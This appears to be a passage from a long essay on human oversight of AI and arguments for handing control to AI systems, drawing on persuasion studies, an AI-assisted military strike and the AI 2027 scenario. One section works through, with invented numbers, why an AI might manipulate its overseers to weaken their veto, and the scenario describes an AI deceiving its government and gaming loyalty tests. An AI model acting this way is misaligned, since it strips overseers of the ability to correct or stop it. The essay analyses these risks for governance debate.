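The scenario doesn't quite have all four marks. A presidential candidate wants Congress to control the AI systems instead, and the committee approves the treaty during an arms race. But suppose Congress had created the committee by law and the treaty had ended the race. The next proposal would then go to an authorized body that was free to refuse it and under no pressure from rivals. The members would presumably still approve it just as quickly.

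### When deference is good judgment

The members might be right to defer. Suppose a committee considers 1,000 proposals, each of which is either good or bad. The AI system judges 99% of them correctly, and the members, working alone, judge 90% correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the results look like this:

| | Members right | Members wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI system right | 891 | 99 |
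| AI system wrong | 9 | 1 |

The members and the system disagree about 108 proposals, and the system is right about 99 of them. The committee would make 100 mistakes if it always followed its own judgment and 10 if it always followed the system. With these numbers, most objections would waste time.

However, the members need some way of knowing that the system is right 99% of the time. Comparing its past advice with what happened afterwards would give them good evidence. In *AI 2027*, much of their evidence is that it persuaded them whenever they objected. A system that could persuade them when they were wrong might also persuade them when they were right, so its success in arguments is weak evidence that it is correct.

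The percentages also make sense only for questions with correct answers, such as how likely China is to break the treaty. How much risk of war to accept in exchange for faster medical progress depends on what people value. The system may estimate the risk better than anyone, but that doesn't entitle it to decide whether the risk is worth taking. People are abdicating rather than deferring when their only evidence that a system is reliable comes from the system itself, or when they let it decide what they want as well as how to get it.

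Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude and considered deference disempowering only when it distorts people's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. They don't object to deference in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to give up authority. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for such distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software. A small number of users called the AI "Master", asked its permission for basic decisions, or told it "you know better than me".

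Signs of actual harm were much rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These figures are probably minimums, because people who regret taking advice may not come back to tell the chatbot. The risk was concentrated in questions about how to live, where an AI system has the weakest claim to know better than the person asking.

### Approval by habit

People can fail to use their judgment in three ways. They may approve without thinking, they may think carefully about information that all comes from the AI system, or the system may persuade them to approve something they otherwise would not. Each failure needs its own check, because a committee could avoid one and still have another.

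Approving out of habit is a particular danger when a system usually performs well. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about videos with help from an AI assistant, which researchers secretly replaced with a deceptive one in the last round. Accuracy fell to about 20% on questions where participants hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but their confidence hardly changed. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work.

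How often reviewers reverse a system's recommendations is weak evidence of whether they are using their own judgment. An official who has approved 2,000 in a row may have stopped reading them, or may have had nothing to correct. A high rate of reversals isn't necessarily a good sign either. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two-thirds of their reversals were mistakes.

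Planting errors and seeing who catches them would be a better test. Airport security agencies do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. A supervisor could mix 20 bad proposals with 980 that experts had already judged good. A careful reviewer might reject 18 of the bad ones, while someone approving by habit would reject none. The careful reviewer's reversal rate would still be under 2%, which could look like rubber-stamping to anyone who didn't know about the planted errors.

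People aren't always inclined to approve AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. The public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Military training may have made the cadets more careful, though they differ from the public in other ways. A short experiment can't show what either group would do after three years with a system that was almost never wrong.

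Reviewers can reduce over-reliance on an AI system by writing down their own decision before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence for this, and evidence that explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance. Explanations help when checking the AI's work is easy compared with doing the task alone. The committee members in *AI 2027* couldn't easily check a treaty that two superhuman systems had designed, so the patient explanations might have made them defer more without helping them judge better.

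### Approval at speed in the Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

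American forces chose targets with the help of Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, since many people can work at once and planners may have reviewed some targets weeks earlier. If 20 teams had split the work evenly that day, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

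How much AI contributed to the Minab strike is in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's headline goes further than this reporting, which describes AI as one of several causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

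The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The US military had not officially accepted responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, Newsweek reports.

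David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. Amodei had said in June that a human always does, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Even if Petraeus is right, his statement establishes only who had formal authority, not whether that person had the time, information and willingness to reject the target.

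The reported causes also point to different failures. If an officer approved the target in seconds because Maven had been right about the previous fifty, that would be approval by habit, and more time would have helped. If the images were old, an officer might have approved the target even after studying them for an hour.

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second system could catch a school the first missed if it used newer images or a current list of schools. If it relied on the same outdated images, it would probably repeat the mistake, and the matching result might make the officer more confident. The military could test both the officers and the software by planting schools and hospitals in target lists during exercises and counting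 how many they miss.

### Decisions based on AI briefings

A reader of Kokotajlo's post on handoffs suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for cases where people make every decision themselves but rely on an AI system for what they know. The reader's example was a president whose briefings and analyses all come from Agent-4. The president might read everything, argue with advisers and often reject Agent-4's recommendations, so counting how often the president overruled Agent-4 would not reveal the problem. But if Agent-4 chooses which facts the president sees, it can settle many questions before the president considers them.

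In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments approve the same treaty based on very different information. The American system, Safer-4, gives the White House an accurate account of the negotiations. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, has secretly betrayed its government and tells its leaders a cover story. American diplomats had warned the Chinese that DeepCent-2 was probably disloyal and had offered a set of tests. DeepCent-2 passed, but the Chinese had older AI models run the tests in data centers whose security DeepCent-2 may have controlled. The Chinese leaders could hardly have discovered what they were approving, however carefully they debated the treaty.

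Experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing bad advice unless they learn the truth from another source. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer 30 hard reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistants that were always right 67% of the time and those that were always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the assistants that were always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for those that were always right.

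Bad advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

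Paying for accuracy helped only a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with AI got 17% right, compared with 33% for those without it. Film trivia at ten cents a question is very different from foreign policy, and the researchers chose questions that would mislead the AI. But "I don't know" almost disappeared as an answer, and officials deciding on a handoff need to be able to say that they don't know enough yet.

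To check an epistemic handoff, people need a source of information that the AI system doesn't control. Checking everything would defeat the purpose of using AI, but people can learn a lot from a sample. Suppose 5% of a system's briefings contain a serious error, and human investigators check 60 randomly chosen briefings against the original documents and witnesses. Their chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, provided they recognize an error when they see it.

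Random checks work much less well against a system that lies only once, about the decision that matters most. A government would therefore have to investigate the largest questions separately, even when the system's record was perfect. The government could ask an AI system from another developer for a second opinion, though two systems trained on much the same data may make the same mistakes. It would also need to keep some statisticians, inspectors and diplomats at work all the time, because it wouldn't know in advance which questions would matter.

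### Consent that persuasion produced

People can have good information and take their time, and still approve something because an AI system argued them into it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

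They were also better at raising money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the advantage came from volume. The AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, while the number of accurate claims predicted this less strongly. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

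These people knew that someone was trying to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds covertly in everyday use, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 people to use the researchers' own chatbot, which worked normally for the first four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

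Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the policy, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. But this doesn't fully explain the weak covert effect, because people who were likely to see more of the arguments were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also passing remarks, which are much weaker than a sustained argument.

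Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could try harder than Velez and colleagues, for instance by training a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions, but it would be more likely to get caught.

The covert result is less reassuring about an oversight committee than about ordinary users. Committee members ask an AI system directly about the decisions in front of them, so the system doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. The result for open conversations is therefore a better guide to their situation. If such conversations moved opinion on a handoff by the same 21 points, and every voter had one before a referendum, a proposal with 35% support would win with 56%. Opinion on a handoff might well be harder to shift than opinion on basic income, which the researchers chose partly because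 few people have firm views on it.

Consent gained by persuasion can still count, because people often change their minds for good reasons. The concern is whether it depends on having heard only one side. A body that has approved a handoff could check this by hearing the best case against it, from people or from another developer's AI, and then voting again. It should hold both sides to the length and speed of a human advocate, or the vote might go to whichever made more claims.

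A delay would help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A body that still approved a handoff after a delay would be relying less on the impression left by one conversation. But people also forget good arguments, so if the majority disappeared, that wouldn't prove the AI had misled anyone. Hearing both sides can also fail if the advocates share an assumption, such as that AI systems must run the economy and the only question is which ones.

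### How a well-meaning AI could empty a veto

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that these failures could occur without competition, carelessness or a dishonest AI. A single AI system with a good aim and no rivals could, in Clark's argument, calculate that bringing them about is the best way to pursue its goal. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people lose influence through a different route, competition among many firms and states.

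Suppose people give a system the goal of making everyone's life go well, and a small group of overseers can stop it or change its goal at any time. Killing people would defeat the goal. But the overseers might switch the system off for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare, such as fear of a lawsuit or pressure from a politician, and the system would then be less able to achieve its goal. The goal therefore gives it a reason to make the overseers less likely to step in, if it can do so without harming people.

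Suppose, using invented numbers, that complete success is worth 100 to the system, and that the overseers have a 10% chance of stepping in, which would reduce that value by 50. The system's expected loss is then 5, leaving an expected value of 95. Lowering the chance to 2% would reduce the expected loss to 1, a gain of 4. Suppose also that an attempt to lower it has a 50% chance of working, takes effort worth 0.5, and has a 1% chance of provoking the overseers to step in, which would raise the loss from the expected 5 to 50. The attempt is then worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 − 0.01 × 45 = 1.05, so the system should make it. If the chance of provoking the overseers were 5%, the attempt would be worth −0.75, and the system would do better to accept the veto.

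The AI system might become so useful that no one dared to switch it off, or it might gradually influence the overseers' reasons for stepping in. The overseers would keep their legal veto but never use it, much as British monarchs have kept theirs without using it since 1708. The overseers might see no rival, feel no pressure and regularly vote to continue the arrangement.

Clark argues that a system may still manipulate its overseers even if its goal includes people's autonomy. Manipulation would then count as harm, but the harm may be far too small to matter if the system adds up everyone's welfare and only the overseers' autonomy suffers. On Clark's assumptions, the harm deters the system only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that manipulation would gain. If manipulation gained 1% of the goal in a world of eight billion people, deterring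 it would take at least 80 million overseers. The result changes if the goal forbids manipulation outright or counts unaccountable rule as a harm to everyone who lives under it.

The argument holds only if the system sees no value in being corrected. A system that thought it might have misunderstood its goal, or that its overseers would catch its mistakes, would have a reason to keep their veto working. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how often systems are that certain. The argument also shows only that the system has an incentive to manipulate its overseers, not that it will. That incentive shrinks as the overseers become less likely to step in, so a system that already behaves well has little to gain from manipulating them.

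Clark distinguishes earned trust from capture. Trust is earned when overseers who can still step in, and who see clearly what the system is doing, decide to leave it alone because it has done well. Overseers are captured when they leave it alone because the system has distorted their information or limited their options. The two can look identical from outside, and even the overseers may be unable to tell them apart. One test is whether the system would gain by changing what the overseers see without changing what it does. If so, it has an incentive to capture them, but investigators would still have to find out whether it had acted on that incentive.

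The distinction becomes harder to apply when overseers can no longer evaluate the system's work. Clark would then classify any decline in their use of the veto as capture, even if the system had never deceived them, because they can no longer make an informed decision not to use it. This seems too strict. A patient who doesn't understand heart surgery can still choose a surgeon sensibly from earlier patients' survival rates, provided the surgeon didn't compile them. Safer-4's overseers could similarly have checked whether its forecasts came true and sent their own inspectors to check whether China was replacing its chips. If the results were good, they could reasonably have approved a treaty they didn't fully understand.

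## Whether it matters that a handoff was chosen

If the treaty that Safer-4 negotiated kept the peace for a hundred years, few of the people living under it would care whether the Oversight Committee had truly chosen it. Some writers judge all handoffs this way, by how well everyone lives afterwards. They would prefer a transfer of control that turned out well, even if no one decided on it, to a bad one that everyone voted for.

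### The case for judging by results

Scott Alexander defended handover in an October 2026 essay, "Against Against Handover". *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Alexander separates two views that critics tend to lump together. Successionists want AI to replace people as rulers of Earth, even if people suffer for it. Handoverists put human interests first but think that having aligned AI systems in control may serve those interests best. Alexander rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible.

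Teslo reads him as preferring the most extreme of his five versions of handover, the one titled "God". The reasoning seems to be that a fully aligned AI wants what is good for people, and a godlike one knows better than they do how to bring it about. More detailed instructions could only get in its way, so people should let it choose. This argument requires the AI to be fully aligned, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that. Someone would still have to decide that the AI was fully aligned, but on this reasoning the decision matters only for what it reveals about the AI.

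Matthew Adelstein gives a longer argument under his pen name, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. It has five main premises:

1. Developers can make AI systems more virtuous than people, because they design them with morality in mind, while evolution shaped people with no regard for it.
2. AI systems will become far more intelligent than people and will decide faster, at a time when rapid technical progress demands many hard decisions.
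3. Most of the good that the future could hold depends on answering difficult moral questions correctly.
4. People are unlikely to find the right answers, or to act on them if they do. Those who conclude that eating meat is wrong, for example, rarely stop.
5. AI systems that reflect carefully on morality, and revise their values when they find good reasons to, are more likely to get the answers right.

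He concludes that people should let such systems make most high-stakes decisions.

Adelstein uses two theories about population to show why moral questions matter. Totalism holds that a world is better the more total well-being it contains, even if that well-being comes from vast numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. Critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its well-being is above a certain level. A world designed around a critical level might achieve only about 1% of what was possible by totalist standards, and a world designed by totalists might be worse than nothing by critical-level standards.

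If no moral theory is correct, Adelstein would have the AI systems act like a parliament in which each theory gets seats in proportion to the supporters it would have after careful reflection. He guesses that a world run on this compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world. He expects that if people stay in charge, no one will steer the world toward a moral goal, and he guesses that such a world would have less than a tenth of the compromise world's value, or less than 1% of the best world's. His argument depends heavily on these guesses. If people could achieve half of the possible value on their own, a handoff could add much less value, and a failed one would destroy much more.

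Adelstein thinks it matters little whether anyone deliberately chooses the handoff. He points out that each generation gives way to the next without deciding to. The comparison holds only in part, since parents die whether or not they approve of their children's values, and they spend about twenty years raising the people who will take over. But before any handoff, Adelstein wants strong evidence that the AI systems aren't secretly scheming. They should also be good at philosophy, open to changing their values, stable in their preferences, intelligent enough for the decisions, and proven in lower-stakes work such as running a company.

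Readers commenting on the essay in Forethought's newsletter asked how anyone could check some of this. One posted a critique in which an AI system objected that testers would need to know the answers to moral questions that philosophers still dispute. Adelstein suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests. He also compares a human veto over a wiser AI to an amateur's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But an amateur can recognize Carlsen's skill because he wins games, and moral philosophy has no such clear measure of success.

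### Dukes and kings

The same reasoning can favor a gradual transfer that no one decides on. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be much better. Such an AI might increase people's effective control, as a good lawyer helps a client get what he wants.

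In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud compared people's prospects to those of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings went from absolute rulers to figureheads. Duvenaud meant this as a warning, but few people now think England should have kept its aristocrats in power, and even the aristocrats' descendants can expect to live decades longer than their ancestors did. A defender of gradual disempowerment could argue that humanity might lose its power just as painlessly.

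But the dukes lost power to other people, and their families kept a share in what replaced it. Their descendants could vote, and could go into banking when land no longer paid, whereas people can't become AI systems. The decline of the aristocracy was also good mainly because millions of ordinary people gained from it. If AI systems have no interests, no one would gain in that way from humanity's decline. Adelstein thinks digital minds probably will have interests and could be so numerous that they matter more than people do.

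Deliberate decisions also helped remove England's aristocrats from power. The Parliament Act of 1911 removed the House of Lords' veto over most laws, after two general elections fought largely over the Lords' resistance to the government.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks people would be unlikely to survive their own disempowerment for long, even if developers had aligned each AI system with its user. Systems that each serve one user can still compete in ways that ruin everyone. The hopeful view of disempowerment assumes AI that looks after people in general, so the two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of AI.

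### Checking the AI and the terms first

People who care only about results still have a reason to want a deliberate decision, because it gives them a chance to assess the AI first. Adelstein's conditions are of little use unless someone checks whether the AI meets them and can stop the handoff if it doesn't. He expects there to be points of decision even in a gradual handoff, since at some stage people would have to give AI systems control of the legal system.

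Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 70% chance of being trustworthy, and that a good handoff is worth 100, a bad one 0, and a human-run future 50. Drifting into the handoff then has an expected value of 70. Now suppose that people test the system first and hand over only if it passes, and that the test passes 90% of trustworthy systems and 20% of untrustworthy ones. They hand over to a trustworthy system 63% of the time and to an untrustworthy one 6% of the time, and they stay in charge the other 31%. Testing raises the expected value to 78.5.

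If a human-run future is worth only 1, in line with Adelstein's guesses, and a failed test is final, testing lowers the expected value to about 63, because rejecting a good system loses almost all the value it would have produced. If developers can instead replace a failed system and try again until one passes, about 91% of the systems that pass will be trustworthy. Testing is then worthwhile however badly people govern, as long as waiting doesn't lose too much value. It is worth even more if a bad handoff would be catastrophic rather than merely worthless.

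Choosing a handoff also lets people set its terms. Adelstein proposes that people keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe. He would also give people a legal way to take power back if the handoff came early. On Forethought's podcast, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed the opposite possibility, that we should "tie ourselves to the mast" as Odysseus did. Odysseus gave his orders before he heard the Sirens, and they applied only until the ship had passed. Either arrangement requires someone to agree to it, and no one does when a ministry drifts into relying on AI.

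Those who judge a handoff by its results can reasonably reply that the people doing the checking may be bad at it. Adelstein expects the most valuable moral advice to be the kind people resist most, because they have already made the changes they found easy. A public vote might therefore reject the wisest AI system and approve one that flatters the voters. Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed the risk that developers would train away moral conclusions that seem weird to them and lock in something mediocre.

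Drift can also produce evidence. An official who hands over parking permits to an AI system learns something about it before handing over building permits, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't respond to problems as they emerge. A country might learn more from years of small trials than from any debate. That is a reason to hold the vote after the trials, but a vote is still needed, because good results with permits are weak evidence about how a system would run an army.

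### Self-rule for its own sake

Teslo would still object if the AI systems governed well. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world or how people would remain useful to one another, and to her the promised utopia looks much closer to a dystopia. Zhou (2026) writes "I do not consent" in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. He has a daughter about to be born and doesn't want her swept up in a future that someone else designed.

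Zhou gives the example of a friend who asked Claude to improve the record for a computer-assisted run through the video game *Pokémon Blue*, which the friend had never attempted. After a couple of days of prompting, the friend had a new world record, but it owed little to the friend's own skill. Zhou thinks the only future worth building is one in which people can perfect themselves, and that an AI that solved all their problems would take that away.

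Adelstein replies that on several plausible views, voting is valuable only because it leads to better decisions. Few people object to excluding children from elections, or think that a public ignorant of medicine must vote on which cancer treatments to develop. But children can vote once they grow up, and cancer patients can refuse a treatment, while a permanent handoff gives people neither a later vote nor a way to refuse.

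One of his readers on Forethought's site made the stronger point that most people already have almost no influence on their government yet still run their own lives, and might run them more freely under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius". This is a problem for anyone who values self-rule for the influence it gives each person, since a single vote almost never changes a national election. It is less of a problem for people who want to belong to a group that governs itself. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, preferred "self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". But colonial rule mostly served the colonizers, so Ghanaians also had practical reasons to end it.

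Zhou adds a reason that applies even if the ruler means well. He thinks every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills, so no settlement can satisfy all of them, and a permanent peace would leave some of them as losers for good. A party that loses an election can win the next one, but in Adelstein's parliament of moral theories, someone whose theory had few seats might only be able to hope that the AI systems' views would change.

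It is harder to say how much self-rule is worth compared with other things. Amodei's statement that society should "never" trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security is too strong as a general rule. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, because Parliament kept extending its own term during the war, and few people think the country gave up governing itself. At the other extreme, Adelstein argues that a handoff could benefit billions of digital minds for each person it disenfranchised, which would outweigh almost any value people place on ruling themselves. That conclusion depends on the guess that such minds will exist, can be happy or suffer, and would do better under AI.

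The argument from self-rule counts not only against drift but also against a free vote to give up self-government forever, much like Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery. Teslo and Zhou would therefore have little reason to welcome a permanent handover just because a fair majority voted for it.

### Someone to answer for it

If people choose a handoff, someone can be held to account when it goes wrong. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, using figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. No one had decided that the software's figures should settle who was guilty of theft, but in practice they often did. A public inquiry heard evidence from 2022 to 2024 to work out who had known what. If a named official had been asked to read a report on Horizon's errors and then approve its figures as proof of theft, the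 official might have refused. If the official had approved them, the victims would have known whom to blame much sooner.

Holding people responsible would work less well for a society-wide handoff. A referendum might spread responsibility across thirty million voters, each of whom could say their own vote changed nothing. If the AI systems controlled the courts and couldn't be removed, the people who had approved the handoff might never be tried, and punishing them wouldn't restore what everyone else had lost.

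Responsibility also doesn't always require a decision. The law often punishes people for failing to prevent harm they should have foreseen, and a minister who let control pass to AI over ten years could be guilty of that. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them, because they feel they can't stop on their own. People who see a danger that clearly can hardly plead ignorance later. But they are harder to identify than someone who signed an order, and each can point to hundreds of colleagues who did the same.

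Fear of blame can also distort decisions. A drug regulator who approves a dangerous medicine will hear from its victims, while patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that faster approval would have saved them. An official who had to sign off on a handoff might likewise refuse a good one to avoid blame.

### A lucky drift and an unlucky vote

In Alder, an invented country, ministries give an AI system one kind of decision after another for thirty years, and no one proposes the transfer as a whole. The system happens to be excellent. Child deaths fall by half, and courts settle disputes in days. In Birch, also invented, parliament debates a handoff for two years with no pressure from a rival. Independent auditors test the system, and 62% of voters choose the handoff over a good alternative. But the auditors miss a flaw, and ten years later the system has ruined the water supply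 and incomes have fallen by a fifth.

Nearly everyone would rather live in Alder. Saying that Birch's people were better off because they had chosen their hardship would give choice far too much weight.

Suppose that 90% of the systems that pass an audit like Birch's work well, compared with half of the systems that countries drift into. Other countries would then do better to copy Birch than Alder. Birch decided sensibly and was unlucky. Its citizens also know which powers they gave away and, if they kept the means to do it, can vote to take them back. Alder's citizens would first have to find out what they had handed over, and there might be no one responsible for noticing if an update made their system worse.

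To see what choice is worth in itself, suppose instead that Birch's system works as well as Alder's and that both countries could drop their systems tomorrow. The only difference left is that Birch's people once agreed to theirs. A woman in Alder can still fairly complain that no one asked her, but it is hard to say how much she has lost, especially if she would have voted yes. So having once chosen an arrangement seems to have some value in itself, but not much. That value also fades, because a child born in Birch after the referendum had no more say than a child born in Alder. If both countries began voting on their systems every ten years, how the systems started would soon hardly matter.

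### When a few people decide for everyone

A deliberate handoff can be worse than a transfer no one chose if only a few people make the choice. Zhou fears that "power-seeking men" will hand humanity's future to a machine because they think they know what is best for everyone. Williams argues that support for handover is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that effective altruists have great influence at AI companies, especially Anthropic. Even if a few dozen people with similar views studied the question for years, considered real alternatives, and decided carefully, they would still have no right to make the decision.

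Drift involves thousands of separate choices, so if one town's AI system handles housing badly, its residents can look at what the next town does and change their approach. After a single handoff to one system, they would have no other town's choice to compare with. Parekh prefers a future where billions of AI systems work for eight billion people to a future where one or two systems run everything.

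A reader of Adelstein's essay raised a related danger. Whoever can rewrite an AI system's values controls everything the system controls, and over enough time someone will probably succeed in rewriting them. If the chance of that is 1% a year, it is about 63% over a century and 95% over three. Adelstein answered that he wants handoffs only to virtuous AI systems, and his essay suggests requiring models from several companies to agree on a plan. The reader was not persuaded, because a company could build a virtuous system to win people's trust and then seize control of it. Requiring several models to agree would help only if different people had the power to rewrite each one.

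Drift spreads power only if people rely on many independent systems. If every town rents the same model from the same company, the towns create a single point of control that none of them voted for. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, raises the concern that a concentration of power in a few entities or in AI itself could be the "default path". It also says that this isn't inevitable and that greater machine intelligence doesn't oblige anyone to accept AI dictators, "benevolent or otherwise". If the concern is justified, drift could concentrate power as much as a secret decision by a few executives, without the study they might have given it. Breaking up that concentration would probably take a deliberate act, such as a law limiting how many public bodies may depend on one supplier.

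### The victims of waiting

Keeping people in charge is also a choice, and it can lead to deaths. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned AI. About 60 million people die each year. If a handoff would prevent one death in twenty, each year of delay would mean about three million preventable deaths. Adelstein also considers the animals that people neglect and the digital minds they might mistreat, and he worries that trying to prevent a handoff in the short term makes it less likely ever to happen.

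How much people would lose by refusing a handoff depends on whether AI's benefits require one. An AI system can design a cancer drug while people go on running the government. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement may not last, because the only alternative to handover he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, refusing a handoff would mean giving up much of what such systems could discover.

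Adelstein's best examples are things people don't want to do, such as making large sacrifices to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Advice from AI systems wouldn't achieve this, because people would ignore it. But voters who would ignore the advice would probably also vote against giving the adviser control, if they understood what it intended to do. Anyone who handed over control anyway would be overruling them for the animals' sake. That might be defensible, as it can be when a majority mistreats a minority, but people would not have chosen the handoff.

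Very high stakes can also be a reason to wait. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that if the future could be vast enough, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that reasoning, if galaxies could be filled with happy minds, as Adelstein hopes, taking decades to check the AI systems first would be justified, unless the delay is itself dangerous, for instance because a reckless state would use the time to build something worse. Even a justified delay would mean that some patients die of diseases that an AI-run health service could have cured.

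A society can keep AI out of a role without choosing to, just as it can drift into handing one over. If a parliament never considers whether AI should run the country's hospitals, and people die whom AI would have saved, no one has decided to accept those deaths. A parliament that debates the question and votes no has at least had to consider them, and it can set a date to revisit its decision.
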